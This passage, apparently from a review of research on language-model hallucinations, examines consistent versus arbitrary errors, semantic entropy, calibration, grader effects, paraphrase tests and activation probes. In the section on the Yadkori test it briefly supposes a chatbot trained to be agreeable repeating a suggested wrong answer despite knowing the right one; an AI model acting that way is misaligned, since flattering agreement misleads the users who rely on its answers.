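A model can also be consistently wrong about a fact that it is able to recall. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, searched for such cases in three steps:

1. They asked trivia questions and real Google searches in a plain format, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They kept the questions that the model consistently got right.
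2. They asked those questions again after a preamble. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test that Bob only needs to pass. They kept the questions that the model now got wrong.
3. They measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer, using the probability of its first token, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, or semantic entropy. An error counted as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

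Between 10% and 40% of the errors passed the threshold. The same questions tended to produce these high-certainty errors under both preambles. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the two sets of high-certainty errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. These errors are therefore unlikely to be mere noise.

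The 10–40% is a share of only the errors on questions that the model had already answered correctly. The threshold for "certain" can also be low. For the base version of Mistral 7B with the child preamble, it was a first-token probability of 0.5, so repeated sampling might well have changed some of these answers. The instruction-tuned version gives stronger evidence, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

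Another problem with the story about Alice and Bob is that a wrong answer from Bob is a reasonable way to continue the text, since most students in the story get at most three of the four questions right and Bob needs only two. The child's request contains no hint that the answer might be wrong.

These errors are recoverable, because the model answers correctly when prompted in the plain format. Anyone who sampled only with the child preamble would consistently see a wrong answer and could easily conclude that the model had learned something false.

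Conversely, the model in the experiment gave many right answers with low certainty, even though it had consistently answered the same questions correctly in the plain format. Low certainty is therefore not a reliable sign that a model lacks the fact.

### Several answers, all of them right

Simhi and colleagues list ambiguous questions among the known causes of low certainty, alongside gaps in knowledge. A model asked for the capital of Georgia might answer Tbilisi half the time and Atlanta the other half, depending on whether it takes Georgia as the country or the US state. The semantic entropy would then be ln 2, or 0.69, the same as if the model were guessing between two candidates.

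Other questions are clear but have several right answers. A model asked to name a moon of Mars might alternate between Phobos and Deimos. Answers can also differ only in detail, like the two dates for the launch of BSkyB's digital service.

None of these answers is a confabulation, because none is wrong. But if a benchmark's reference answer is Phobos, a strict grader marks Deimos as an error, and the high entropy seems to have predicted that error. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed reference answers don't reflect how flexible a conversation can be. Questions like this can raise the AUROC of semantic entropy without showing that it detects ignorance.

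### Separating an open question from a missing fact

Statisticians distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing being predicted, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing information. Uncertainty in answering a question about the moons of Mars seems to be aleatoric, while uncertainty about a stranger's birthday seems to be epistemic.

Ielanskyi and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty more technically, as uncertainty about what the model's parameters should be. They point out that confabulation research mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty, because it draws all its samples from one model with fixed parameters. By this definition, DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday show aleatoric uncertainty, even though they result from a missing fact.

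The textbook way to isolate the epistemic part is to compare several models:

I(C; w | x) = H(C | x) − average of H(C | x, w) over the models w.

C is the meaning of the answer, and the first term on the right is the entropy of all the models' answers pooled together. The difference is large if each model gives nearly all its probability to a different answer. But suppose the birthday is missing from the training data of ten models, and each gives every date a probability of 1/365. The pooled entropy and the average entropy are then both ln 365, so the difference is zero. The formula measures only disagreement between models, so it gives no epistemic uncertainty here even though all ten lack the same fact.

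Another approach removes the ambiguity from the question. If R is the way a model reads the question, and each answer comes from one reading, then

H(C | x) = I(C; R | x) + H(C | R, x).

The first term on the right is the variation from different readings of the question, and the second is the variation that remains once the reading is fixed. When someone specifies the US state of Georgia, a model that knows its capital always answers Atlanta, so all the original variation came from the readings. Clarifying the birthday question doesn't reduce the variation, so all of it is in the second term. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou and others, 2024) develops a method that uses clarifications to separate the two terms. The method can't help with the question about the moons of Mars, which has only one reading.

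Yadkori and others (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, propose a test that could work for questions with several right answers. They put an earlier answer into the prompt, ask the question again, and use mutual information to measure how much the new answer depends on the old one. If a model knows both moons of Mars, seeing "Deimos" in the prompt shouldn't change its answers much. If it is guessing a birthday, a date in the prompt may pull the next guess towards it. The test may be less reliable for a chatbot trained to be agreeable, which might repeat a suggested answer even when it would otherwise answer correctly.

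### When agreement predicts accuracy

These exceptions would matter less if agreement between samples were usually a good guide to accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is in more than 650 experiments. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's *semantic confidence*. A model is semantically calibrated if, on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

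Nothing in pretraining explicitly asks for this, since the loss concerns tokens, not meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration emerges anyway because miscalibration wastes probability. Suppose that on some set of questions a model has 70% semantic confidence but its leading answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The average loss changes by

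−0.6 ln s + ln(0.3 + 0.7s).

The loss is lowest at s = 0.64, where it falls by 0.023 and confidence falls to 60%. If no adjustment of this kind can lower a model's loss, the model must already be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a single threshold on a statement's probability, whereas this version covers every level of confidence in a meaning.

But a language model has to make the adjustment one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities of possible first tokens, such as "Paris", "It's" and "The". It can do that only if it can estimate, before writing anything, how likely its answer is to be "Paris", but it doesn't have to estimate whether that answer is correct.

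Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such easy improvements remain. They assume that pretraining finds all of these improvements, and have only partial proofs that it does.

The experiments agree with the prediction. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and the questions covered trivia, harder facts and two levels of mathematics. Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated whether they answered in a word or a sentence. We would expect this if the spread over meanings is largely independent of wording.

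For base models and ordinary factual questions, this strongly supports treating agreement among samples as a sign that the answer is right. It also implies that consistent errors are rare in that setting, because a calibrated model is almost always right when almost all its samples agree. However, the theory covers only questions that resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues say it doesn't apply to TruthfulQA. That benchmark collects questions that people often answer incorrectly, so a model can be calibrated on questions in general and still be overconfident on these.

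### How post-training and reasoning change the spread

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which can change how much the answers vary without changing the model's knowledge. Suppose a calibrated base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time on each question in a set. If it keeps sampling in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the more common answer, it is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards only right answers therefore pushes it towards always giving the more common answer.

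If the training took full effect, the model would give 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, all with a semantic entropy of zero. Confabulations would have become consistent errors, even though the model had neither learned nor forgotten any facts.

Real post-training is less extreme, but many of the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version that was then trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The results fit the theory, because imitation uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and preference optimisation does not. Simhi and colleagues also found more high-certainty errors in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

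Semantic entropy can still be useful when a model is overconfident. AUROC depends only on how the questions are ordered by entropy, so it doesn't change if post-training lowers the entropy of every question but keeps that order. The 2024 study tested only chat and instruction-tuned models, and semantic entropy still averaged an AUROC of 0.790. But an entropy cut-off chosen on a base model could miss many errors in its chat version.

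Reasoning can have the opposite effect. When base models worked through school mathematics step by step, they became underconfident. Their most common final answer was nearly always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. If a model reaches the right answer in 40% of attempts and each of four wrong answers in 15%, the semantic entropy is 1.50, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five answers, yet choosing the most common answer gets the problem right.

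The wrong answers in this example are confabulations by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, because they change with the random seed. But the model evidently knows enough to solve the problem, and the errors look more like mistakes in its working than a lack of knowledge.

The theory also predicts this loss of calibration, because a model can't predict which final answer it will reach before working through a hard problem. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five base versions of Qwen2.5 to predict the spread of each model's final answers from the question alone. The better an add-on could do this, the better calibrated the model was. The test used only one family of models and one set of mathematics problems, but it could predict which settings would be poorly calibrated without needing the right answers.

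### Graders, length and changes in the rankings

All these results depend on a grader that decides which answers are right. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared six detection methods under two graders, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and GPT-4o mini. The following table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over three question-answering datasets. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet are computed from the model's activations.

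| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised word-level entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

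Changing the grader moved semantic entropy from third place to first for Llama and from second to first for Mistral. For Llama, eRank fell from first to fourth. Semantic entropy rose mainly because the other methods' scores fell more. For Mistral, its own score fell by 0.07.

The paper's most striking figure, a 45.9% drop, is for perplexity with Mistral on one dataset, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Relative to the original value, that is a 31% drop. The 45.9% figure comes from dividing the difference by the lower score.

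Three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers to check the two graders, a language model and a measure of word overlap. The language model's grades matched theirs much more closely. The researchers chose the sample to include many answers that the two graders had marked differently, so it shows which grader to prefer when they disagree, but not how often either is right overall.

The study counted refusals as hallucinations in its judge-based scores, which can inflate the AUROC of semantic entropy if the clustering step puts differently worded refusals in separate clusters.

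The ranking also depends on how the model formats its answers. When the prompt included five worked examples, perplexity scored slightly higher than semantic entropy for Llama under the language-model judge (0.784 against 0.773). The examples probably made the answers shorter and more uniform, so semantic entropy had less variation in wording to remove. For Mistral, semantic entropy still scored well above perplexity (0.732 against 0.645).

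Researchers disagree about how well length alone predicts errors. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple measures, such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length, rival or beat semantic entropy. In earlier tests by Santilli and colleagues, answer length ranked last when language models graded the answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that answer length was among the best three methods 31% of the time when they averaged the judgments of several language models, and 56% of the time with the grader that gave it the best result.

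The measures differ, which may explain part of the disagreement. The standard deviation of length compares several samples, so it is partly a crude measure of variation in content. If a model names a different person each time and adds different details, the lengths of its answers will differ too. Length can also reflect real difficulty, or long refusals that the grader counts as errors. Removing refusals and matching right and wrong answers by length would help distinguish these explanations.

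Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model grades the answers and contributes to the uncertainty score, its mistakes may affect both. Semantic entropy is exposed to this risk because it often uses a language model to compare meanings. If one model does both jobs and treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, it raises the entropy and may also mark one answer wrong when grading it against the other. The high entropy then appears to have detected an error, when the model was only too strict.

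Judges also disagree about the same answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, and averaging four judges roughly halved it. Many published differences between detection methods are smaller than 0.04, including the gap between semantic entropy and perplexity for Llama with worked examples.

### How many errors are arbitrary

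In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues concluded from the low score of a simple trained classifier that confabulations are "a principal category of errors". The low score is not conclusive evidence for this claim.

The AUROC offers another way to approach the question. Let π be the share of wrong answers that come with at least some variation in meaning. The AUROC, A, is then a weighted average,

A = π × A_varied + (1 − π) × A_consistent,

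where the two terms are the AUROCs for each kind of error against the right answers. A_varied can't exceed 1. A_consistent can't exceed 0.5, because a consistent error has an entropy of zero and can at best tie with a right answer. It follows that

π ≥ 2A − 1.

| Test of semantic entropy | AUROC | Minimum share of errors with some variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, average of 30 combinations of model and dataset | 0.790 | 58% |
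| *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 0.760 | 52% |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral 7B, judge | 0.712 | 42% |
| TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues | 0.58 | 16% |

The 2024 result therefore gives some information about error types. On average, more than half the wrong answers came with some measured variation in meaning. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion more than their argument about the classifier does.

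The formula still doesn't measure the share of errors that are arbitrary. It gives only the minimum share that vary, so an AUROC of 0.58 would be compatible with anything from 16% of errors varying to all of them. It also counts any variation at all. A model that gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten has a semantic entropy above zero, but its error is closer to a learned misconception than to a random guess. Differences in detail, reworded refusals and clustering mistakes also add to the count.

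A direct measurement would start with the wrong answers. Researchers could remove the refusals, sample each question many times, check the clusters by hand and report how often the model repeated the same wrong answer. The result would depend on where they drew the line between arbitrary and consistent errors, so they would need to publish the whole distribution.

The count would also depend on the questions. Questions about obscure birthdays would produce mostly varying errors, while questions about popular myths would produce mostly repeated ones. To find out which kind is more common in everyday use, the researchers would need a sample of real users' questions. They would have to repeat the count for each model and temperature, since post-training and sampling settings can both turn one kind of error into the other.

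## Rephrasing the question to test whether the model can reach the answer

Some researchers reword the question, because a model that names Hamburg as the capital of Germany might name Berlin under another wording, and repeatedly sampling answers to the original question can't show this. If a rewording that adds no information produces the right answer, the parameters presumably held something that led to it, so a missing fact doesn't explain the first error.

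A correct answer to a reworded question is evidence that the model already had the fact only if the new wording doesn't contain a hint and the answer isn't a lucky guess. "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and "*The Origin of Species* is a book by whom?" give the model the same information, but "Which English naturalist wrote *The Origin of Species*?" narrows the possible answers. If every rewording fails, the model may lack the fact, or the researchers may not have tried a wording that works.

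### Early tests with reworded prompts

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a model that can't correctly complete "Obama is a __ by profession" might still complete "Obama worked as a __", so any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. They searched automatically for better prompts and combined the answers, which raised accuracy on a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts from 31.1% to 39.6%.

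In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models give the same answer when a query is reworded. They collected 328 paraphrases for 38 kinds of fact and found that every model they tried had poor consistency, though consistency was much better for some kinds of fact than for others.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which builds on the same benchmark, treats a model as consistent if paraphrasing the query doesn't change its answer, so a model that always names the same wrong city counts as consistent. To find out whether a model knows the answer, researchers have to record which wordings produce the right one.

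### Separating ignorance from error

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested whether three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters knew the answers to factual questions. They started with 30,000 trivia questions and 30,000 real Google searches. They asked each question in a plain format with three worked examples, and drew one answer by greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers were right, they counted the fact as known. If all six were wrong, they attributed the error to ignorance. They set aside the questions in between, which were about 5% in a trial run.

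The researchers then repeated the known questions with one of these in front: an instruction to be factual, a request for explanations in the voice of some character, the story of Alice and Bob that *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also uses, or three questions with wrong answers. Any error at this stage was an error despite knowledge. For example, Gemma 2 9B correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron in the plain format, but called it a pentagon after an instruction to be truthful.

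To see whether ignorance and error need different remedies, they put one more sentence at the start of the prompt, telling the model to be entirely factual and precise regardless of any issues in the text. They tried this on up to 500 errors of each kind. Averaging the published results over the three models and two datasets gives the following rates:

| Added before the question | Known questions the model now got wrong | Errors despite knowledge that the extra sentence corrected | Errors from ignorance that it corrected |
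|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual | 7% | 23% | 2.0% |
| Request in a character's voice | 8% | 27% | 2.3% |
| Alice and Bob | 9% | 23% | 1.4% |
| Three wrong answers | 18% | 27% | 2.2% |

The extra sentence contains no facts about the question, yet it corrected about a quarter of the errors made despite knowledge and only 2% of the errors from ignorance. This is good evidence that the six-answer test detects a real difference between the two kinds of error. Simhi and colleagues attribute the 2% to questions that they had wrongly classified as unknown.

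The content of the extra sentence may matter less than the fact that it changes the prompt. In the top row, the prompt already told the model to be factual, and repeating the instruction in nearly the same words corrected 23% of the errors. The model may have been almost equally likely to give either of two answers, so almost any change to the prompt could change which one it gave.

Some of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer may also come from the prompt format. The plain prompt has three worked examples, while each altered prompt has only one, except the prompt with wrong answers. Grading required an exact match to the reference answer within the first five tokens. A model that had seen fewer examples might begin with a full sentence and hit that limit before reaching the answer. The printed examples, such as the pentagon, are real mistakes, but the study doesn't give the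 share of errors caused by the cut-off.

The classification was fairly stable. When the researchers changed the temperature, the number of samples, the worked examples or the length of the answer, the labels agreed 92–94% of the time on average. Agreement fell to about 80% when they removed the worked examples.

The errors were specific to each model. Any two models knew largely the same trivia answers, with an overlap of around 0.8 (1 means identical sets). The published overlaps for questions that models got wrong despite knowing the answer were only 0.1 to 0.36. A list of such questions for one model is therefore of limited use for testing another.

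### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A model could also have stored a fact but fail to produce it in the plain format, and this method would then classify the error as ignorance. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test can find such cases by restoring the text that originally surrounded the fact. They applied it to 13 models.

Many errors in small models occur because the model never stored the fact. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts in the test, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Frontier models encode nearly all of the facts, and most of their errors are failures of recall.

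The gap between what a model encodes and what it recalls is wider for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. A wrong answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't encoded the fact. These results are compatible with Kalai and colleagues' theory, which concerns facts that never appeared in the training data, because models have probably seen most of Wikipedia.

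The direction of the question also affects recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text and 74% when it ran in reverse. With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise the answer to a reverse question more easily than they could produce it.

Intermediate reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, and less than 20% of those they didn't encode. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored, though some deduction from related facts may also contribute.

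The test for encoding doesn't meet the no-hint condition, because it gives the model about a hundred words of source text. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess from that text, so the passage should work as a reminder without giving the answer away. Their test measures recall with a strong cue, while a paraphrase test measures what a model can do with only the question.

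They also compared bare questions that kept the wording of the source with more conversational versions. In 104 statistical tests covering all the models, phrasing made no significant difference to overall success rates. But equal rates can hide changes in individual answers. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right in each version, 20 questions could have gone from right to wrong and 20 others from wrong to right. The finding implies that neither style is better in general, but testing by paraphrase depends on how often rewording a question turns a wrong answer into a right one, which these tests didn't measure.

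### Thirty rewordings of every question

Kim and colleagues designed their experiment to measure that, using the definitions of persistent and recoverable errors given earlier. The questions have short, unambiguous answers and come from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions with easily verified answers. The two main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

For each question they varied three things:

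- *The wording.* A language model wrote 30 paraphrases, which the researchers checked for equivalent meaning and for hints.
- *The instruction.* Three versions asked in different words for a short answer and nothing else. A fourth asked for the most likely answer and added "If uncertain, say: I don't know."
- *The decoding.* One setting was greedy, and four combined a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7 with one of two cut-offs that exclude the least likely tokens.

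With the three plain instructions, this makes 30 × 3 × 5 = 450 combinations per question. With ten paraphrases per question, the labels came out as follows:

| Instructions | Persistent error | Recoverable error | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plain ones | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| The same three, plus the invitation to say "I don't know" | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The shares are proportions of the questions that a model didn't answer correctly at first. The researchers selected the questions, so the shares aren't estimates of how common each kind of error is in everyday use.

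Adding one sentence that gave the models permission to express uncertainty left almost no questions in the persistent category. If the models had firmly learned false answers to these questions, we would expect more of those answers to persist. But one expression of doubt is enough for the label "expressed uncertainty", so a model could receive it despite giving false answers under every other condition. The table also can't show whether the permission made the models decline questions they could have answered, because one right answer determines the label no matter how often a model declines.

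The recoverable share could hardly have fallen when the researchers added the fourth instruction, because every right answer from the first three still counted. The new instruction also gave the model more chances to answer each question correctly. Those extra chances would produce a rise like the one from 0.62 to 0.64 even if the instruction itself did not make the model more accurate.

### Why about ten rewordings give stable labels

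Writing and running 30 paraphrases per question takes a lot of work, so Kim and colleagues tested whether smaller sets drawn from the 30 would produce the same labels as the full set. With about ten paraphrases, agreement with the full set reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the rate at which questions moved from persistent to recoverable had levelled off. The curves were similar for Phi-3, Phi-4 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

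The success rates show why ten paraphrases are enough. The median recoverable error in Gemma 3 12B had a success rate of 0.17, or 5 right answers in 30 paraphrases. Ten paraphrases drawn at random from those 30 have an 89% chance of including at least one of the five. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median was 0.13, or 4 in 30, and the chance is 82%. Persistent errors have no right answers among the 30, so they keep the same label in any subset.

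This kind of stability is weak evidence that the labels are correct. The ten paraphrases come from the same 30 that define the standard, which makes agreement more likely. An "at least one" rule also tends to give the same label each time, whether the right answers come from memory or from guessing. The labels for Llama agreed 85% of the time across decoding settings, though the wording of its responses matched only 34% of the time. This suggests that the labels don't depend much on the decoding setting, but a model that guesses at a steady rate could produce the same pattern.

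### Which errors can be corrected

The practical value of the labels depends on whether they predict which remedies work. Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of them rely on some estimate of uncertainty, which they derive from the words of the response, from agreement between samples or from the model's activations. With the plain instructions, those seven gave the following averages:

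| | Persistent error | Recoverable error | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that the method failed to flag | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Share of flagged cases that it corrected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0% |

The methods were about equally good at noticing persistent and recoverable errors, but they corrected far more of the recoverable ones. They were best at flagging responses that already admitted doubt, where a reader needs the least help. When the model was invited to say "I don't know", the methods missed half of the few persistent errors that remained. Results vary widely between methods, so the small differences in the first row mean little, but the gap in the second row is too large to dismiss.

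One objection is that the result is circular. A persistent error is by definition one that no change of prompt fixed, so methods that change the prompt seem bound to fail on it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods received only the original question, never the paraphrases or labels. They add that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrasing, such as those that alter decoding or work on activations.

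The reply addresses the charge that the methods repeated the labelling procedure, but not the effect of selection. A question is labelled "recoverable" because small changes had already turned its answer from wrong to right at least once. A dummy method that asked the question again in other words would therefore correct the median recoverable error about 13–17% of the time and a persistent one almost never. The 29.5% is higher, but the dummy method is a fairer comparison than zero. The dummy method's average success rate may also be higher than its median, which would make the methods' contribution even smaller.

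Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of persistent errors, about 20%. This fits the view that the model lacks those facts. But these methods still corrected fewer persistent errors than recoverable ones, even though outside knowledge should supply missing facts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often doesn't contain the fact the model needs.

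Faulty questions could be another reason. If the reference answer is wrong, or the grader rejects a valid alternative, no rewording or document can produce a "correct" response, and the question is classed as persistent. Calderon and colleagues hand-checked 237 facts for which four frontier models had all failed at least one question, and found that 43 (18%) were of low quality. In a sample of 50 facts where three of the four models had failed, they found only 3 errors (6%).

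### Whether one right answer is luck

The more times a model guesses, the more likely it is to be right at least once. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one right answer is 40% in ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 79% in 30. The right-hand column below gives the chance of passing the stricter test that Calderon and colleagues use for each question, which requires more than half of eight answers to be right.

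| What the model is doing | Chance per try | At least 1 right in 10 | At least 1 right in 30 | At least 5 right in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a birthday | 1/365 | 3% | 8% | almost 0 |
| Guessing among 20 candidates | 5% | 40% | 79% | under 0.01% |
| Guessing among 6 candidates | 17% | 84% | over 99% | 0.5% |
| Guessing between 2 candidates | 50% | over 99% | over 99% | 36% |

The paraphrase test is therefore fairly reliable for birthdays but nearly useless for a choice such as KRAS G12C or G12D, where a guess would often pass even the stricter test. Kim and colleagues do not correct for chance in either the main text or the appendices of their paper.

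The median success rates of 0.17 and 0.13 help show how serious this is. If all the recoverable errors in Gemma came from guessing at a 5% rate, only 2% of them would have five or more right answers in 30. About half do, so guessing at that rate can't explain the typical case. But a model that had narrowed the answer down to six candidates and picked one at random would also have a success rate of 0.17. It would have some relevant information, for instance that the answer is a Scottish footballer of the 1970s, but not the answer itself. Questions below the median, with perhaps one or two right answers in 30, are even weaker evidence that the model has the answer.

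Simhi and colleagues' results provide another rough check. After six wrong answers in the plain format, a new prompt produced the right answer about 2% of the time. If each question had an independent 2% chance with each new prompt, about 45% would get at least one right answer in 30 prompts and count as "recoverable" errors. If the 2% came entirely from a few misclassified questions that the model could really answer, 30 prompts would recover only about 2%. The average is the same in both cases, so only repeated trials on each question could show which is closer to the truth.

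Real rewordings aren't independent tries either. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, it will tend to repeat that answer across many paraphrases, especially with greedy decoding, so lucky successes are rarer than the table implies. But the experiment tried several instructions and decoding settings for each paraphrase, which gave the model more chances to be right by luck.

Calderon and colleagues raise the same problem when discussing reasoning. They argue that a model that goes from no right answers in eight to two in eight has made the right answer more available, but that this may only mean its answers have become more varied. Better access to a stored fact should also make the model right more consistently. In the reasoning models they tested, intermediate reasoning improved both availability and consistency. In Gemma 3 12B, one of the two models in the paraphrase experiment, step-by-step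 prompting made at least one right answer more likely but made the model less consistent. This is direct evidence that, for that model, a change of prompt can raise the "at least one" score without improving recall.

The persistent share of 0.36 is also not a reliable upper limit on the share of unreachable facts. Each lucky guess moves a question out of the persistent category, so the true share could be higher.

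### Whether the rewordings give the answer away

A paraphrase could also succeed because it contains a hint that the checks missed. To answer this objection, Kim and colleagues computed

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q),

where A is the right answer, Q the original question and V a paraphrase. If a paraphrase leaked the answer, it should make the answer more probable, and ΔI should be positive. The values centred near zero for recoverable and persistent errors alike. They conclude that the paraphrases add no information and that the right answers come from the model.

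This makes it unlikely that many of the paraphrases leaked the answer. But the label depends on the few wordings that worked, not on the typical one. If 25 of 30 paraphrases leave the probability of the answer unchanged and 5 raise it, the changes can still centre on zero, even though those 5 determine the label.

A positive ΔI on the successful wordings also doesn't show whether the rewording gave away a hint or improved recall. A paraphrase that happens to match a sentence in the training data would raise the probability of the right answer without containing any clue, which is the effect the test is meant to detect. A ΔI near zero on those wordings would suggest that the rewording did little, and that the right answer came from a near tie between answers or from chance in sampling. Publishing ΔI separately for the successful wordings would help identify these cases.

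Asking the question several times in each wording would be more informative. Suppose a model answers 5 of 30 paraphrases correctly. If it gets those five right in nearly every sample and the other 25 wrong, the wording controls whether it reaches the fact. If it instead answers correctly in about one sample in six for every paraphrase, the wording makes no difference, and the model is confabulating in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Both cases have a success rate of 0.17 and receive the same label.

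Researchers could correct for lucky guesses by using a decoy. Before the experiment, they would choose a plausible wrong answer to each question, such as another footballer from the same team, and then count the questions for which it appeared at least once across the same 30 rewordings. If the right answer appeared for 62% of the questions and the decoy for 10%, lucky guesses would be a minor problem. If the decoy appeared for 50%, most of the "recoverable" errors could have been recovered by guessing.

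## Looking for knowledge in the model's internal states

Rewording a question can reveal a stored fact only if some wording gets the model to output it. Researchers can also look directly at the model's activations, the numbers it computes in producing an answer. They train a probe on the activations and test how well it predicts whether the answer will be right, how much repeated answers would differ in meaning, or which of several candidate answers is correct.

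A high score shows that the activations contain useful information, but only further controls can show whether that information is knowledge of the fact or, say, a sign that the question is hard.

### Predicting whether the answer will be right

Anthropic's 2022 study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used P(True), a method that prompts a model to judge a proposed answer. The researchers also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The estimates rose when the prompt included relevant source material, as they should. They partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated on them.

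Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied where in a response the activations best predict correctness. Many earlier probes read the last token. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", the last token can come long after the answer. Orgad and colleagues had a language model locate the words that decide whether the response is right, here "Hartford", and trained probes on the activations at that point. They excluded refusals. Some of their AUROCs were as follows:

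| Source of the score | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True), applied to the answer words | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
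| Probe at the answer words | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer words did best in every column, but for Llama on TriviaQA it beat the lowest token score by only 0.04, so most of that signal was already in the output.

To see whether a probe works on unfamiliar kinds of question, Orgad and colleagues trained one on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. They reported the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever was larger. That number can't fall below 0.5, so it means little that most were above 0.5. They also subtracted the AUROC of the lowest token score, which gives a more informative comparison. Little transfer remained, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as answering trivia questions and naming the actors in films. They conclude that these models have no single internal signal of truth.

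They also tested whether activations reveal what kind of error a model is making. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the model's activations as it generated the greedy answer. The probes recognised questions with more than ten different answers quite well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions that got the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. This is disappointing because a probe would be most useful for consistent errors, which repeated sampling misses.

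*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is drawing on a real association between the two, so its activations may look much like those for a correct answer. The study reports that these errors are more common on popular topics, and that detectors catch them less reliably than they catch wrong answers unconnected to the subject. Cho and colleagues' probes did well on common misconceptions, but only on supplied answers, not on the model's own errors.

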